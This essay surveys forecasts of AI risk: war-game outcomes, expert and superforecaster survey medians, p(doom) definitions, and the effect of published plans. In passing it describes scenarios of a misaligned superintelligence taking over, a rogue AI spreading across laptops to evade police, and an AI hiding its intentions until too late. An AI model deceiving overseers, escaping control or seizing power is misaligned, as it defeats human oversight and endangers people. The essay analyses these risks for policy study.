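The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, though these may not directly show how likely each outcome is. Most begin a few months before companies automate AI research, and they usually end with superintelligent systems that could easily take over if they were misaligned. Players agree on a global shutdown in many games, though not most, and usually too late.

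About four games ended in the same position, with time running out before it was clear who would win. Governments had shut most data centres and were working out how to restart development safely. The United States, China or both had a covert project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving from laptop to laptop to escape the police.

The set-up of a crisis game shapes its results, so even though this outcome occurred in four games in 100, it isn't necessarily 4% likely. Its recurrence still gives planners a specific situation to prepare for that they might not have imagined.

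About ten other games assumed from the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though a couple failed. Even if the games were a random sample of real deals, two failures in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 3% and 56%.

One kind of failure seems to have happened about twice. Governments limited compute without monitoring how researchers used it, and made little progress on alignment over several years. Then a new American administration removed the limits, and the race to superintelligence ended in a takeover.

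### What a wider panel expects

The estimates so far come from one small group that is promoting a plan. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) draws on a wider range of people. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. It reports the median, or middle, answer from each group.

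**Government restrictions.** The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. After 2028, this implies a 16 to 18% chance each year if no government has yet acted, so the experts don't seem to think a restriction is much more likely in any one year than another.

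Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought that dangerous capabilities had already arrived, citing Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Forecasters who expected a later restriction argued that companies' own restraint would replace government action, and that governments tend to regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

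Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. Kokotajlo cites what seems to be the same order as evidence that governments can change course quickly. Both can be right, because Kokotajlo is judging political will and the institute is applying a rule about release dates.

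Restricting one release is also a much smaller step than Plan A. If Plan A began by 2030, its ceiling on capability would almost certainly block some release, so a forecaster who gives the restriction a 50% chance can't consistently give Plan A by that date much more than 50%, but could give it only 1%.

**A major accident or attack.** The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

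Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, assuming it happens at all. Without that assumption, the experts' figures work out to roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. If governments will sign a deal only after a disaster of this size, these figures suggest that the deal would probably come well after Kokotajlo's median date for automated research.

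**Catastrophe.** The institute defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. It asked about AI-related catastrophe in two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

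| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk up to 2030 by more than 12, but the risk over the longer periods by only 5. That makes sense, because a world with slow progress until 2030 could still have an intelligence explosion in 2040.

The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 in the rapid world at only 5%. Kokotajlo expects something close to that world and thinks losing control is more likely than not, so their disagreement can't be only about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Some of it may come from the definition of catastrophe, since AI systems could take control without killing a tenth of humanity. They probably also disagree about what people would do in time. Several forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a catastrophe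 could happen, while Kokotajlo fears that a misaligned system would hide its intentions until it was too late.

The table doesn't show that a treaty to slow AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five. Progress might be slow because the technology proved difficult or because investors lost interest, and either would make the world different in many ways. A treaty that held back powerful AI while chips piled up would also carry dangers that a natural plateau wouldn't.

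The forecasting question closest to concentrated power was how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. If AI progress is rapid, experts give about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have joined them, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Forecasters who gave higher numbers thought rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

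This measures only part of the danger Kokotajlo describes. If a company quietly used its AI to sway elections, the country's score might not change for years.

### Why the numbers don't add up

A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to advanced AI ending badly. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of such estimates, explains that the people on it are answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Someone could answer 5% to the first and 40% to the last without contradicting themselves.

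Estimates on narrower questions can also cover different outcomes. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the team as giving a covert project less than a 10% chance of victory in the team's scenario. The estimate of about 20% mentioned earlier also includes cases where a project only comes close enough to victory to force the others to act.

| Event | Assuming | Who estimated it | Probability |
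|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A or something like it | Nothing | AI 2040 team, July 2026 | 5–20% |
| Plan A | Nothing | Kokotajlo, quoted by Frazier, August 2026 | 18% |
| A race under light rules | Nothing | Kokotajlo, quoted by Frazier, August 2026 | 20% |
| Total catastrophe | Plan A happens | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | About 15% |
| AI systems turn on people | Current conditions | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Over 50% |
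| A slowdown collapses or degrades within ten years | Governments agree to one | A member of the AI 2040 team, 2026 | About 50% |
| A government restricts an AI release by 2030 | Nothing | Experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | 50% |
| AI-driven harm event by 2050 | Nothing | Experts; superforecasters; public, May–June 2026 | 62%; 70%; 35% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Experts, May–June 2026 | 10% |
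| At least four authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Experts, May–June 2026 | About 25% |

The probabilities of Plan A (18%), a restricted release (50%) and a major harm event (62%) add up to 130%. They can total more than 100% because all three outcomes could happen together, and one might cause another. The 100% limit applies only to outcomes that exclude each other, such as Plan A and Plan D as the main American policy in a given year.

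Estimates that rest on different assumptions can't be compared without the probability of each assumption. Two people could accept the experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and still disagree about the overall risk because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. If we ignore speeds in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%), while someone who gives it a 60% chance would put it at 6.8%.

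A median can also hide the answers that matter most for policy. If five experts give 1%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 60%, the median is 5% but the average is about 19%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know that two of the five put the risk at 30% or higher.

The causes of catastrophe also overlap. In the rapid world, the median expert puts catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow world. Some forecasters thought AI was increasingly involved in every route to disaster, making a catastrophe without it hard to imagine, while others treated the remaining dangers as separate. If a sabotaged data centre led to nuclear war, they might disagree about whether AI had caused the deaths. Some forecasters could therefore include the risk of war under MAIM in their AI estimates while others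 leave it out.

Globaia also compares the estimates with safety limits for other technologies, most of which are rates per year or per use. A 10% risk between now and 2100 is about 0.14% (1 in 700) a year if the annual risk is constant. Compton's limit for the first atomic test, three in a million, applied to a single day, so it isn't directly comparable even with this annual figure. However, the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units.

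The results also depend on who is asked. People who join a project about the dangers of superintelligence were probably worried before they joined. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody has a track record with forecasts that reach as far ahead as 2100.

Politics may be the hardest part to forecast, which is a reason for caution about Kokotajlo's own 18% estimate. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are not at all good at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. For example, he said almost everyone he knew had expected jobs to drive public concern about AI and few people to take superintelligence seriously. Many Americans now seem to fear an AI takeover, and others object to data centres' water use.

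### Outcomes without a usable forecast

None of these figures gives the chance that one state will sabotage another's AI project, that several states will build AGI together, or that rival AI systems will keep one another in check. These outcomes are difficult to forecast partly because it is hard to write a question about them that someone could later settle.

- **A US–China agreement.** The incident channel announced in September 2026 might count as an "AI agreement", although it limits nothing. A better question would ask whether both governments will publish a limit on AI training and let the other side inspect at least one data centre by a given date.
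- **A joint project.** A small shared institute for safety research could qualify under loose wording. The question should require that the project control a large share of its members' AI chips, and that they restrict similar work elsewhere.
- **Sabotage.** A question about military attacks on data centres would have resolved as "yes" in March 2026, when Iran hit Amazon's sites for reasons unrelated to any AI race. A question about attacks meant to delay an AI project would be closer to MAIM, but a successful covert attack might look like a technical fault and never count.
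- **A collapse after chips have piled up.** This can happen only if governments first agree to a slowdown. At Kokotajlo's odds, a forecasting platform would have to cancel the question about 82% of the time, which gives forecasters little reason to study it.
- **A balance among AI systems.** This is a condition that lasts or fails over years, so no single event would settle it. Forecasters could predict whether three developers will stay within three months of one another, but comparable strength doesn't show that their systems would oppose one another.

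Even an accurate forecast of sabotage would be weak evidence of whether the threat of sabotage was deterring states. If mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) worked perfectly, no state would bid for dominance and no rival would attack. There would also be no attacks if no state had considered one.

### Forecasts that change the odds

The AI Futures Project published its plan partly to make it more likely to happen. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Kokotajlo likewise hopes that discussing options that look impossible today will help make them possible. If they are right, the 5 to 20% probability depends partly on how many people read the plan.

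Publishing a forecast can also make a deal less likely. If American officials read that Plan A has a 10% chance, they may focus on racing, and Chinese officials who see this may conclude that 10% was too high. A warning of catastrophe, such as AI 2027, can instead help prevent the outcome it predicts.

For someone deciding whether to work on a plan, the plan's probability matters less than how much their work could change that probability. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without Plan A, the lowest figure consistent with Kokotajlo's view of current conditions, and 15% with it. Raising the chance of Plan A from 10% to 11% would then cut the overall risk by about a third of a percentage point. If the catastrophe meant human extinction, that would be a very large benefit, even though Plan A would still probably not happen. The benefit would be much smaller if the experts are right that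 the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is only 10% even with rapid progress.
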